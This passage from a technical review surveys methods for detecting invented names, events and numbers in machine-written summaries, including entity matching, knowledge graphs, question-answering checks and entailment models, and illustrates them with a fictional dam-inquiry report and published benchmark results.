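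Letting a program compile the list from the source by itself is riskier. In *Improving Automatic Quotation Attribution in Literary Novels* (2023), the tool BookNLP recognised 83 per cent of the 63 characters in *A Room with a View* but only 67 per cent of the 51 in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Another tool, GutenTag, recognised 48 and 25 per cent. If a character is missing from the list, a correct mention in the summary looks like an invention. Searching the text directly avoids this error.

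Matching can fail when either the report or the summary uses a description instead of a name. If the report uses only "the road below the dam" and the summary uses the road's real name, the search fails. If the summary uses "the valley road", the recogniser may not mark it as a name, and the program then has nothing to look up. Xiao and Carenini give an example in which an article places a statue in Portsmouth and the summary places it in Hampshire, the county that contains Portsmouth. They count this as an inconsistency, though a reviewer could approve it in a few seconds.

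Synonyms can reverse a ranking. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, describe a medical example in which name matching ranked a summary with invented conditions above a sound one that used everyday terms such as "heart attack". The sound summary ranked higher only after they used a medical thesaurus to link equivalent terms.

For numbers and dates, Katwe and colleagues accept four kinds of match:

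- the same value in another notation, such as "2.5K" for 2,500
- a value within 5 per cent, such as "approximately 2.5 million" for 2,487,000
- a value that follows by arithmetic, such as a half-year total from two quarterly figures
- a date that the program can work out, such as "last Tuesday" from the date of publication

The 5 per cent rule works for sums of money and crowd sizes but not for years. Five per cent of 2026 is about 100 years, so a program that treated years as ordinary numbers would accept almost any modern date. Even an exact date match proves little about S3, because the report may mention 8 March for a different reason.

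### Names that are true but not in the source

A name can be missing from the source and still be right. One BBC article mentions only "Mr Juncker", but its machine-written summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The example comes from Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They labelled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries by BART, using Wikipedia and Google where the article did not settle the matter:

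| Entity in the summary | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Not supported, but true | 15.5% |
| Not supported, and false or impossible to verify | 14.8% |
| In the article, but misused | 1.9% |

Cao and colleagues found that about half of the unsupported entities were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found more than nine in ten additions false. The results may differ because Cao and colleagues studied another summariser and judged single entities instead of longer passages.

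They wanted to train models to avoid false additions without losing useful background, so they separated the two. Their detector estimates how likely a model is to write an entity where it appears in the summary, first without the article and then with it. If both probabilities are low, the entity is probably false. A simple classifier combines the two probabilities with a check on whether the article contains the entity.

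The detector was 91 per cent accurate at classifying entities as true or false, compared with 81 per cent for searching the article for the entity's words. The two methods were almost equally accurate at classifying whether the article supported the entity (93.1 and 92.9 per cent), but that test left out misused entities, which a word search is likely to accept.

For the dam report, both groups count as unsupported. Cao and colleagues labelled an entity false if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it, so a real but obscure road inspector would be labelled false. When sorting entities into supported, true and false, their detector recognised only 56 per cent of the false ones, so a checker that accepted apparently true additions would also accept many invented ones.

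A real name can also make a fabrication more convincing. Xiao and Carenini show a summary in which Ivan Watson, a real CNN correspondent whom the source article never mentions, joins a family waiting to leave Yemen.

### From names to relations

To catch S4, a checker has to compare who did what, usually as *triples* of subject, verb and object. S4 gives (Adeyemi, ordered, evacuation), while the report gives (Price, ordered, evacuation), so the subjects do not match.

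A triple leaves out the date and place. Fan, Aumiller and Gertz (2023), in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling*, credit the use of triples to Goodrich and colleagues (2019) and extend the triple to seven slots: who acts, any negation, the action, what it affects, who receives something, when and where. For each fact in the summary, their program finds the most similar fact in the source. With equal weights and exact matching, the score is the share of filled slots that agree.

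If the dam report records a January meeting between Adeyemi and Price, the summary's (Adeyemi, met, Price, 8 March) matches it in three of four slots and scores 0.75. S4 matches in two of three slots and scores 0.67. The invented meeting scores higher although it is the more damaging error, and with plain triples, which have no date slot, it would match perfectly.

Like a splitter, the program has to work out who "she" or "the chief engineer" is, a step called *coreference resolution*. Fan and colleagues tried copying each fact for every combination of expressions, so five ways of referring to Adeyemi and four for Price would turn one meeting into 20 facts. Across three sets of news summaries, this raised the average correlation with human ratings only from 0.43 to 0.45, and they concluded that the gain was mostly not worth the computation. The extra copies could matter more in a long report,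 where whole pages may refer to someone only by title.

*Dependency arcs* divide a sentence more finely. They are links drawn by a parser, a program that analyses grammar, between each word and the words that depend on it. In S4, one arc joins "ordered" to its subject, "Adeyemi", and another joins it to its object, "evacuation". In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), Goyal and Durrett trained a model to judge separately whether the source supports each arc. Such a model can reject the first arc and accept the second, so a reviewer can see which link is wrong. It can also recognise that "military takeover" supports "military coup".

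Looking for identical arcs gave the right answer 74.2 per cent of the time, barely more than always answering "supported" (72.7 per cent). The trained model reached 88.4 per cent. However, Goyal and Durrett tested it on pairs of single sentences, using automatic labels that agreed with their own labels in 82 per cent of cases. They also assume that two sentences describe the same event unless there is direct evidence against it. That is reasonable for a sentence and its paraphrase, but with a 300-page report it could lead the model to accept S3 as supported if any page mentioned a meeting.

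The verdicts on individual arcs still have to be combined into one verdict on the summary. Goyal and Durrett average them, because relying on the worst arc proved very unstable. The later *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) rejects a summary if a single arc fails. This stricter rule is better for finding fabrications, because an average can hide a single error.

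### Knowledge graphs

Triples that share a person or place can be joined into a *knowledge graph*, with entities as points and relations as lines between them. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, build one graph from the source and one from a model's answer to a legal question. They then calculate two shares:

entity grounding = entities in the answer that match the source or the question ÷ all entities in the answer

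relation preservation = relations in the answer that match the source or the question ÷ all relations in the answer

The combined score weights entities at about 0.7 and relations at about 0.3. Names in the question count as grounded, so if a user asks what Clara Moss did, her name passes even if it does not appear in the source.

Noël and colleagues report results as AUC, the chance that a checker ranks a random faithful item above a random unfaithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Matching entities alone scored 0.87, matching relations alone scored 0.65, and matching both scored 0.89. Relations added little partly because many of the test's errors were names swapped for others that did not appear in the document, which entity matching can catch by itself. The documents were only about 450 to 650 words long.

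They also prove that an answer scores 1 on both measures if its graph fits inside the source's graph, and they call such an answer provably grounded. The proof covers only what the extraction kept. If the extraction dropped the date, the meeting in S3 would fit inside a graph that contained the January meeting.

*GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the graphs along with the texts. Across seven test sets, this raised the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 65.3 to 71.1 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 73.6 per cent without graphs. GraphCheck did worse than some rival methods on the two sets with the longest summaries, and Chen and colleagues suggest that triples lose details there. The documents they describe as long averaged 500 words at most.

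Newer graphs can keep more detail. In *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) attach qualifiers to each fact, which could preserve a date. But they build their graphs from the model's responses, without a source, so the method cannot show whether the inquiry recorded a meeting.

### The Composite Hallucination Index

Katwe and colleagues combine names, relations and quantities in the Composite Hallucination Index (CHI). It compares the source (I, for input), a human-written reference summary (R) and the generated summary (G). In the formulas, n(G) is the number of items in the generated summary, n(IG) the number it shares with the source, and so on.

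| Factor | Entities and quantities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| EF, kept from source and reference | 3n(IRG) ÷ (n(I) + n(R) + n(G)) | The same |
| PH, shared with the reference | 2n(RG) ÷ (n(R) + n(G)) | The same |
| OF, over-focus | 2n(IG) ÷ (n(I) + n(G)) | 2(n(IG) − n(IRG)) ÷ (n(I) + n(G)) |
| NH, in neither source nor reference | (n(G) − n(RG) − n(IG) + n(IRG)) ÷ n(G) | The same |
| LF, lost focus | (n(R) − n(IR) + n(IRG)) ÷ (n(R) + n(G)) | (n(IR) − n(IRG)) ÷ n(G) |
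| LH, wrongly assembled relations | None | 2(n(R) − n(IR) − n(RG) + n(IRG)) ÷ (n(I) + n(G)) |

The entity score is:

EHI = (e^EF + e^PH) ÷ (e^EF + e^PH + e^OF + e^NH + e^LF)

The quantity score, QHI, has the same form. The relation score, RHI*, adds e^LH to the bottom line. The index is their harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply:

CHI = 3 ÷ (1/EHI + 1/RHI* + 1/QHI)

Suppose the dam report names 100 people and a human-written summary names only Adeyemi and Price. A generated summary that names the same two has an EHI of 0.51. Adding an invented person, Clara Moss, lowers it only slightly, to 0.46.

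Lost focus should measure what the summary left out, but the entity version rises as the summary correctly keeps more names. Because every entity factor lies between 0 and 1, EHI cannot exceed 2e ÷ (2e + 3), or about 0.64, and the same limit applies to QHI. Yet Katwe and colleagues illustrate the index with an EHI of 0.92 and a QHI of 0.95.

The main test used 100 news articles, each summarised by 16 systems. Experts rated the summaries for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. CHI's ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.66 with the average of the four ratings, the highest of any measure compared. But only the consistency rating concerns faithfulness, and CHI's correlation with that rating was 0.25, against 0.51 for the relation score by itself.

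For single summaries, CHI's correlation with consistency was 0.08, while MiniCheck's was 0.38. Katwe and colleagues recommend MiniCheck for flagging unfaithful summaries and CHI for comparing models.

CHI also needs a reliable reference summary, which a reader who wants a summary of the dam report probably doesn't have. The main test used older systems, such as BART and T5. In a further test on four subject areas, the average article length ranged from 410 to 1,796 words.

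### What a longer source changes

Searching for twenty names in a whole book takes almost no computation. Matching relations takes more, because a program first has to extract facts from every page as triples. *GraphEval+*, a method in *Graphing the Truth* (2025), then reduces the number of comparisons by checking each triple from the output against only the most similar triples from the source. If a report yielded 10,000 triples and its summary 30, full comparison would take 300,000 checks. Comparing each summary triple with its ten closest matches would take 300, but it brings back the risk of missing a relevant passage.

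Chance matches also become more common as the source names more people. Suppose one person in a hundred is called Clara. If names are independent, a source with 30 people has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one Clara, and a source with 500 people has a 99 per cent chance. For a surname that one person in a thousand has, the chance rises from 3 to 39 per cent. A rule that accepts a match on any part of a name is therefore much weaker for a long source.

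In *Mahānāma* (2025), a set of annotations for a very long literary work, 47 per cent of the entities share a name with another entity. It helps to require the full name at least once and to show the reviewer the page where the program found it.

The same applies to numbers. A report with 1,000 figures contains 499,500 pairs, so a rule that accepts any total equal to the sum of a pair would pass many invented totals.

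A name search misses invented events such as S3, however long the source is. Only 26 entities account for half of all mentions in *Mahānāma*, and summaries concentrate on such main characters. Missing invented events is a serious gap, since Kim and colleagues found that most errors in book summaries concern events and states. Relation matching could in principle catch such events, but the tests above used sources averaging under 2,000 words, while the dam report has about 150,000.

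### Detecting invented names as a model writes

A newer approach detects invented entities from the model's internal computations instead of searching the source. A language model computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each token it writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to estimate from hidden states whether a token belongs to an invented entity.

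In one study, several models wrote long answers to questions about people, court cases and scientific topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84 per cent of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test with planted errors, this method caught 81 per cent of the errors but wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities.

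The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87 and the stronger one 0.90, compared with 0.71 for the best measure based on the model's uncertainty. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the stronger probe caught 72 per cent of the invented entities, which Obeso and colleagues consider too few for practical use.

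A probe needs access to hidden states, which commercial chatbot providers generally do not give users. But users can run a finished text through an open model and apply the probe there. In tests across five models, the probes' AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on text another model had written.

The larger obstacle for summaries is that the labels came from the web. Obeso and colleagues trained the probes to recognise entities that conflict with world knowledge, not contradictions of a supplied source or false relations between real entities. A probe might therefore flag Ruth Adeyemi, whom no website mentions, and miss Ivan Watson in a summary of an article that never names him. Obeso and colleagues point to earlier probes by CH-Wang and colleagues (2024) that come closer to this task because they learned to detect content that conflicts with a supplied document.

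## Asking the same questions of the summary and the source

A name search cannot detect the invented meeting in S3, but a question about the meeting might. If a summary is faithful, a question about something in it should have the same answer in the source. A program can write such questions, look for the answers in both texts and compare them.

### From a statement to a question

Most of these checks follow four steps:

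1. Pick a phrase in the summary, usually a name or another noun phrase, as the expected answer.
2. Write a question that the phrase answers.
3. Answer the question from the source alone, or report that the source contains no answer.
4. Compare the two answers.

For S4, the program might pick "Adeyemi" and generate the question "Who ordered the evacuation?" The answer in the report is Price, so the reviewer can see both the distortion and the correct name.

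A fabrication works differently because the source has no right answer to offer. The model that answers the questions has to recognise this, and its mistakes do not all matter equally. Suppose the dam report never says who closed the road, but does describe a police roadblock in another town, a January meeting between Adeyemi and Price, and a witness who believed that Adeyemi had ordered the evacuation:

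| Statement | Expected answer | Question | Right result | Possible mistake | Verdict after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Clara Moss | Who closed the road? | No answer | The police | Flagged anyway |
| S2 | The road | What did Inspector Clara Moss close? | No answer | The road | Passed |
| S3 | Price | Whom did Adeyemi meet on 8 March? | No answer | Price | Passed |
| S3 | The evacuation | What did Adeyemi and Price agree to delay? | No answer | The evacuation | Passed |
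| S4 | Adeyemi | Who ordered the evacuation? | Price | Adeyemi | Passed |

A bad guess does no harm in the first row, because Clara Moss is not in the report and no answer taken from it can match her name. In the other rows on S2 and S3, the expected answer appears in the report, and a model that guesses will probably choose it. Catching S3 therefore depends entirely on the model classifying the question as unanswerable.

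Using only noun phrases as expected answers in step 1 makes that decision harder, because the verb always ends up in the question. For example, "Whom did Adeyemi meet on 8 March?" presupposes that she met somebody, which is what needs checking.

### QAGS, FEQA and QuestEval

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced a method called QAGS. It picks ten names and noun phrases from a summary, writes 100 candidate questions and discards those that the summary cannot answer. It then answers up to 20 of the rest twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score is the word overlap between the two answers, averaged over the questions.

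Three people judged each sentence of 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 summaries of BBC articles. The correlation between QAGS and these judgments was 0.55 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.17 for the BBC summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The best of the older measures, which count shared words, reached 0.30 and 0.13.

One example resembles S3. A rugby report said that Ryan Hall went to the sin bin for the first time in his career, and the summary changed this to a first trip to "Leeds Rhino", a garbled version of his own club's name. QAGS generated a question about who was sent to "Leeds Rhino" for the first time, and the answering model correctly found no answer in the report.

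Wang and colleagues also checked 400 questions from the BBC set by hand. About 8 per cent were sensible questions that could not be answered from the article, usually because the summary contained an invented fact. But the model answered 32.5 per cent of the questions wrongly when using the article, compared with 1.75 per cent when using the summary. The summaries were one sentence long and the articles were short news stories, so a fairly small increase in length came with a much higher error rate.

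FEQA (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) answers each question only from the source and uses the phrase picked in step 1 as the summary's answer, which removes one chance for error. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.32 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.26 on BBC ones. These figures are not comparable with those for QAGS, because Durmus and colleagues scored single sentences and left out any that a system had copied from the article.

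In a manual check of 100 questions, the answering model behaved correctly on 78. In 14 per cent of cases it either missed that a question had no answer or wrongly reported that there was none. It made more mistakes on longer articles. Comparing answers by their words caused further errors, since "Donald Trump" only partly matches "the President of the United States Donald Trump".

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added questions written from the source and answered from the summary, to find out what the summary had left out. On a large set of news summaries, the combined score had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of consistency. Using only the questions written from the summary raised the correlation to 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the paper's own version of QAGS. Questions written from the source would never mention a person the summary invented, such as Clara Moss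 in the dam report example, so someone looking for fabrications should leave them out.

Scialom and colleagues also trained QuestEval's answering model on extra unanswerable questions, which they made by pairing each question with a passage from a different example. The gain was small (from 0.425 to 0.437 in one comparison). These questions are fairly easy to recognise as unanswerable, because a question about a football transfer might be paired with a passage about tax. The question about 8 March is much harder, since the report has whole chapters on Adeyemi, Price and the evacuation. It is more like the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a standard training set, which people deliberately wrote to look answerable.

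### Which component matters most

By 2021 several question-based methods existed, and their results disagreed. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, took such a method apart and changed one component at a time. They measured how well each version separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in six collections of news summaries:

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best combination | 77.5% |
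| Only names as expected answers | 66.4% |
| Weakest question writer | 67.0% |
| Other answering models | 75.7–77.4% |
| Answers must match exactly | 68.4% |
| Answers compared by shared words | 71.7% |
| Only whether the source has an answer | 73.3% |
| A guess accepted when the source has no answer | 72.1% |
| Questions that the summary cannot answer left in | 73.8% |
| Both of the last two changes | 67.4% |

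Restricting the questions to names hurt performance the most. The summaries averaged only three names but more than ten noun phrases, so most of their content went unchecked.

The choice of question-writing model mattered almost as much, and the best one wrote rather clumsy questions. For a summary about the football pundit Paul Merson, it produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", but the answering model still found the right phrase. A more fluent model's question was simply what Merson was not happy with. The answer was reasonable but in different words, and it scored only 0.30 although the summary was correct. The best model's questions were longer (about 17 tokens, against 10 for the others) and stayed close to the summary's wording, which probably helped the answering model find the right place.

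Changing the answering model made little difference, and Fabbri and colleagues concluded that skill at answering questions was not the bottleneck. But in all these runs, the same separate model decided whether a question had an answer at all, so the comparison covers only what happened after that decision. The test for S3 depends entirely on that decision.

Two other rows show how much depends on judging whether the source answers a question. Recording only whether the source had an answer worked better than comparing the words of the answers, though it would miss S4, whose question does have an answer. Accuracy fell by more than five points when the method accepted the model's best guess for questions judged unanswerable. Fabbri and colleagues explain that the expected phrase may occur in the source in a different context. The model then returns that phrase, the two answers match, and the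 method misses the error. It would miss S3 in the same way if the model returned "Price" from a page about the January meeting.

Giving a score of zero whenever the model classifies a question as unanswerable can penalize a correct summary. One article reported that the band Twisted Sister would perform two shows, and the summary correctly said that "the band" would. The model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so the summary scored zero on it. If the model had been required to answer, it would have answered "Twisted Sister" and scored 0.80.

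On the final test, QAFactEval scored 77.8 per cent, compared with 68.2 for QuestEval and 75.7 for the best entailment model, which judges directly whether one text supports another. Combining question answering with entailment and tuning the result on labelled examples raised the score to 79.5. The sources were again short news articles.

### Language models that write and answer the questions

Earlier methods needed separately trained models to write questions, answer them and compare the answers. A prompted language model can now do all three. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, asked GPT-3.5 to write yes-or-no questions and to answer "unknown" when a text did not contain the answer. If the model answers yes or no from the summary but "unknown" from the source, the summary's claim counts as an invention.

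Yes-or-no questions suit invented events. "Did Adeyemi and Price meet on 8 March?" does not assume that they met, and an answer of "no" or "unknown" from the source would show that S3 is unsupported. There is also no need to compare the wording of answers. The question writer still has to be careful, because "Did Adeyemi and Price agree to delay the evacuation at their meeting on 8 March?" assumes that they met.

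One summariser in the experiment served as a useful control because it copied two sentences from each article, so its summaries could not contain inventions. GPT-3.5 still marked 9.6 per cent of the questions about these summaries as involving invented content, and in total about 20 per cent of the questions got different answers from the summary and the article. When Gilhuly and Shahzad had the same model list the facts in these summaries and check each one against the article, it wrongly rejected 12 per cent. They prefer this more direct method, partly because listing everything in a summary is easier than writing questions that cover it all.

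At a rate of 9.6 per cent, checking a faithful summary of 25 statements with three questions per statement would produce about seven false reports of fabrication. Newer models than GPT-3.5 should do better, but these articles were at most 400 words long.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for longer documents. A language model writes four to ten questions about the summary, including "how" and "why" questions, and ranks them by importance. It then receives the document and all the questions in one prompt, so it reads the source only once. The prompt includes instructions to infer nothing and to return "UNANSWERABLE" if the information is missing.

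For n questions, with sᵢ as the similarity between the two answers to question i, the score is:

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢ, counting only those sᵢ above 0.6

An "UNANSWERABLE" has nothing in common with the summary's answer, so it adds zero to the score, as does a completely wrong name. The score therefore treats S3 and S4 alike, but a reviewer needs to treat them differently because only S4 comes with a rival answer to look up. It is better to keep the two kinds of result separate and to store the passage behind every answer.

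The limit of ten questions leaves much of a longer summary unchecked, as does the limit of ten claims in the program by Oukelmoun and colleagues. Ranking by importance helps with S3, which any reader would consider important, but the road closure in S2 might never become a question.

### Rival answers and accumulated errors

The answering model can read a short article in full, but for the dam report it needs either a very long input or a search, which may miss the relevant passage.

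A long source also contains more than one plausible answer to a question. Wang and colleagues found a few questions with a single answer in the summary and several in the article, even though their articles were short. The problem is much worse in an inquiry report, which records conflicting testimony before its findings. "Who ordered the evacuation?" might lead to Price's order on page 212, to the mistaken witness on page 90 or to an evacuation drill in an earlier year. The program should collect every answer and its location so that a person can decide which passage states the inquiry's own finding.

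Adding details to a question reduces the number of events it could refer to. "Who ordered the evacuation on 9 March?" rules out the drill. But each added detail is also an assumption, and if the summary invented that detail, the question repeats it. "Whom did Adeyemi meet on 8 March to discuss delaying the evacuation?" is precise but misleads the model more. It seems safer to ask first whether the event happened with those participants on that date, and to ask about the details only if the source confirms it.

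Errors also accumulate across the steps. Suppose, for a supported statement, the program writes a usable question 95 per cent of the time, the search finds the right passage 85 per cent of the time, the model reads it correctly 90 per cent, and the comparison recognises the match 95 per cent. If the steps fail independently, all four succeed for only 69 per cent of supported statements (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95). Most of the other 31 per cent would become false alarms.

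The effect is partly reversed for an invented event. If the search returns nothing relevant to S3, the model returns "no answer", which is correct, but only because the search missed the related passage. A better search retrieves the passage about the January meeting, which may lead the model to answer "Price" incorrectly. A weak search can therefore make a checker look good at detecting inventions if the test contains few supported statements.

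### Results on papers and government reports

Tests on long summaries are scarce. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, collected 204 summaries of scientific papers and 204 of government reports, written by 12 versions of two summarising models. Three annotators judged every sentence. The table gives the correlation between each automatic method and their judgments of factual consistency:

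| Method | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|
| FEQA (questions) | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| QUAL (questions) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Matching of subject-verb-object triples | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| SummaC (entailment) | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| BARTScore, trained on similar documents | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The question-based methods did worst of these five, and FEQA's scores were almost unrelated to the human judgments. The comparison was somewhat unfair, however, because FEQA and QUAL could not read long inputs. Koh and colleagues instead gave them extracts chosen for their overlap with a human-written summary, so a correct statement could look invented if a machine-written summary drew on another part of the paper. FEQA also improved to 0.22 on the papers with an answering model trained on scientific text. The low scores therefore reflect the extracts and components as well as the basic idea.

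Nguyen and colleagues tested their newer method on the same summaries. With a 32-billion-parameter model, Kendall's tau was 0.49 on the papers, which means the method agreed with the annotators on about three pairs in four. On the government reports, tau was between 0.03 and 0.27, depending on how the program compared answers, and none of these results was distinguishable from chance. QuestEval scored 0.27 on the papers and −0.18 on the reports.

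The values fit a ranking of the 12 summarising systems better than a ranking of single summaries. If so, they show which system tends to be more faithful but are little evidence of whether the method would find one invented meeting. The documents were also not very long by current standards. Koh and colleagues describe sources averaging somewhat over 6,000 tokens, so the average of about 27,000 words given in *LongSumEval* is probably a count of characters. The dam report would be about thirty times as long.

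### Answering questions about whole novels

For book-length sources, the closest evidence covers only the answering step. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions about 103 novels with the help of online plot summaries that the tested models could not see. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens and the Chinese ones more than 320,000. To prevent models from answering from memory, the researchers removed every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book.

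Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6 per cent of the questions correctly when it received the entire novel. When it received only the three passages that an embedding search ranked highest, it scored 50.1 per cent, and no model scored above 52.3 per cent. When models could run up to eight searches, Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 64.8 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably score higher.

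The results with three passages are the most relevant to detecting fabrications, because there the prompt allowed a model to say that the passages did not contain the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 50.1 per cent of the questions correctly, and Du and colleagues report that 17.8 per cent of the answers it attempted were wrong. These figures imply that it attempted about 61 per cent of the questions and declined the other 39 per cent. A checker built this way would report a missing answer for roughly two in five questions that the book does answer. Questions about a summary should be easier, since Du and colleagues wrote theirs to require several passages, but the rate would have to fall a long way before a missing answer was good evidence of a fabrication.

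Reading the whole novel avoids the failed search, but *SagaScale* does not test whether a model can recognise a question that the text doesn't answer. All 100 questions that Du and colleagues checked by hand were answerable from the book, and the prompt for the whole-novel test gave the model no way to decline. A model could therefore score 79.6 per cent and still always invent an answer when its source doesn't contain one, such as "Price" when asked whom Adeyemi met on 8 March.

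## Testing statements with entailment models

Turning S3 into a question lets the answering model guess. An *entailment model* instead takes the statement itself, together with a passage, and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. The three probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI), and they call the three verdicts entailment, contradiction and neutral.

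### Supported, contradicted or left open

Here are the four statements about the dam, each with the closest passage in the report. The probabilities are invented.

| Statement | Closest passage | Supported | Contradicted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Adeyemi warned in writing on 3 March | Her letter of 3 March | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| S2: Clara Moss closed the road | A police roadblock in another town | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
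| S3: Adeyemi and Price met on 8 March and agreed to delay | Their meeting in January | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| S4: Adeyemi ordered the evacuation | Price's order at 04:10 on 9 March | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Unlike a distortion, which usually conflicts with the passage that contains the correct version, a fabrication usually conflicts with nothing in the source. A meeting in January does not rule out another in March, so "left open" is the right verdict on S3. Even the contradiction verdict on S4 assumes that the passage and the statement concern the same order, since Adeyemi and Price could each have given one.

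"Left open" is also the right verdict for almost every pairing of a true statement with a passage. If a program cuts the dam report into 400 passages, one supports S1 and the other 399 leave it open, while all 400 leave S3 open. Weak support from even the best passage therefore suggests that a statement is fabricated.

Some checkers use two verdicts instead of three. *MiniCheck* merges "contradicted" and "left open" into "unsupported", because contradictions are rare in its test data. An "unsupported" verdict is enough to flag a statement, but the reviewer then has to work out whether the flag is an S3 or an S4.

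### FactCC and SummaC

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) needed far more training examples than people could label, so they wrote a program to make them from sentences in CNN and Daily Mail articles. The program made correct examples by leaving sentences unchanged or paraphrasing them through translation into another language and back, and incorrect ones by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or adding or removing a "not". They trained BERT, an early language model, on the resulting examples, about a million in total, to judge whether a sentence is consistent with a whole article.

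The FactCC checker reached a balanced accuracy of 74 per cent on 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summaries. The same model scored about 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, when trained on standard entailment or fact-checking datasets instead.

However, every name swapped into FactCC's training examples came from the same article, so the model was trained on distortions like S4 but never on an invented person like Clara Moss. Kryściński and colleagues also removed the "neutral" examples from the two standard collections, so none of the models they compared had been trained on statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In a later comparison, FactCC scored 76 per cent on its own test collection but only 58 per cent on the BBC summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues, where most errors are additions.

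A second version of FactCC also marked the relevant words in the article and the suspicious words in the summary. When paid annotators could see these marks, they took 178 seconds per example instead of 225. Their agreement with each other rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kryściński and colleagues compared each summary sentence with the whole article because a single source sentence may depend on its neighbours. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) argued against this approach because entailment models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences, and in pilot experiments the models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a short article supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence.

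SummaC instead compares every summary sentence with every source sentence. For the same example, the probabilities of support were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

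The simple version of SummaC averages the bottom row, which gives 0.67. A trained version uses the distribution of values in each column, so a single unusually high score has less effect.

Across six collections of news summaries, the trained version had a balanced accuracy of 74.4 per cent and the simple one 72.1. An entailment model that read the whole article at once scored 61.3, QuestEval scored 69.4, and a search for names missing from the article scored 56.8. Laban and colleagues also tried different combinations of the three probabilities. With their best entailment model, using only the probability of support worked best, and adding the other two lowered the score to 74.0.

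Comparing each summary statement with every sentence of a 300-page report is feasible. SummaC processed about 430 articles a minute on one graphics card. With 33 sentences per article and one sentence to check, that is roughly 14,000 pairs a minute. If the dam report has 7,500 sentences, 25 statements make 187,500 pairs, which would take about 13 minutes. Missing context is a bigger problem than time. If the report did describe the meeting, it might say "They agreed to put it off until the morning." On its own, that sentence doesn't identify who agreed or what they put off, so it can't support any particular statement about the meeting.

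### AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore (2023) splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, a compromise between single sentences and the whole document. It scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the sentence's highest score, and averages these scores across the summary. Its model has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase.

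MiniCheck needed less than one per cent as many examples, because its developers designed them to be difficult. One of its two methods starts from a claim and works backwards to a document:

1. A language model splits the claim into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
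4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, the new document counts as not supporting the claim.

For the fact "Adeyemi met Price on 8 March", the two sentences might be "Adeyemi spent all of 8 March at the dam" and "Price visited the dam on 8 March and spoke to everyone there". Without the second sentence, the document still mentions Adeyemi, the dam and the date, but it no longer implies a meeting. This is much closer to S3 than anything in FactCC's training data, because the unsupported claim contradicts nothing and all its parts look familiar.

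The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence, the program removes the section's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judges after each removal whether the remaining text still supports the summary's facts. The two methods produced 14,000 synthetic examples, which the developers combined with 21,000 from an existing entailment collection. People who checked 80 of the synthetic examples found that about four in five had the right label. Even so, the best MiniCheck model's accuracy fell from 74.7 to 59.9 per cent when the developers trained it without the synthetic examples.

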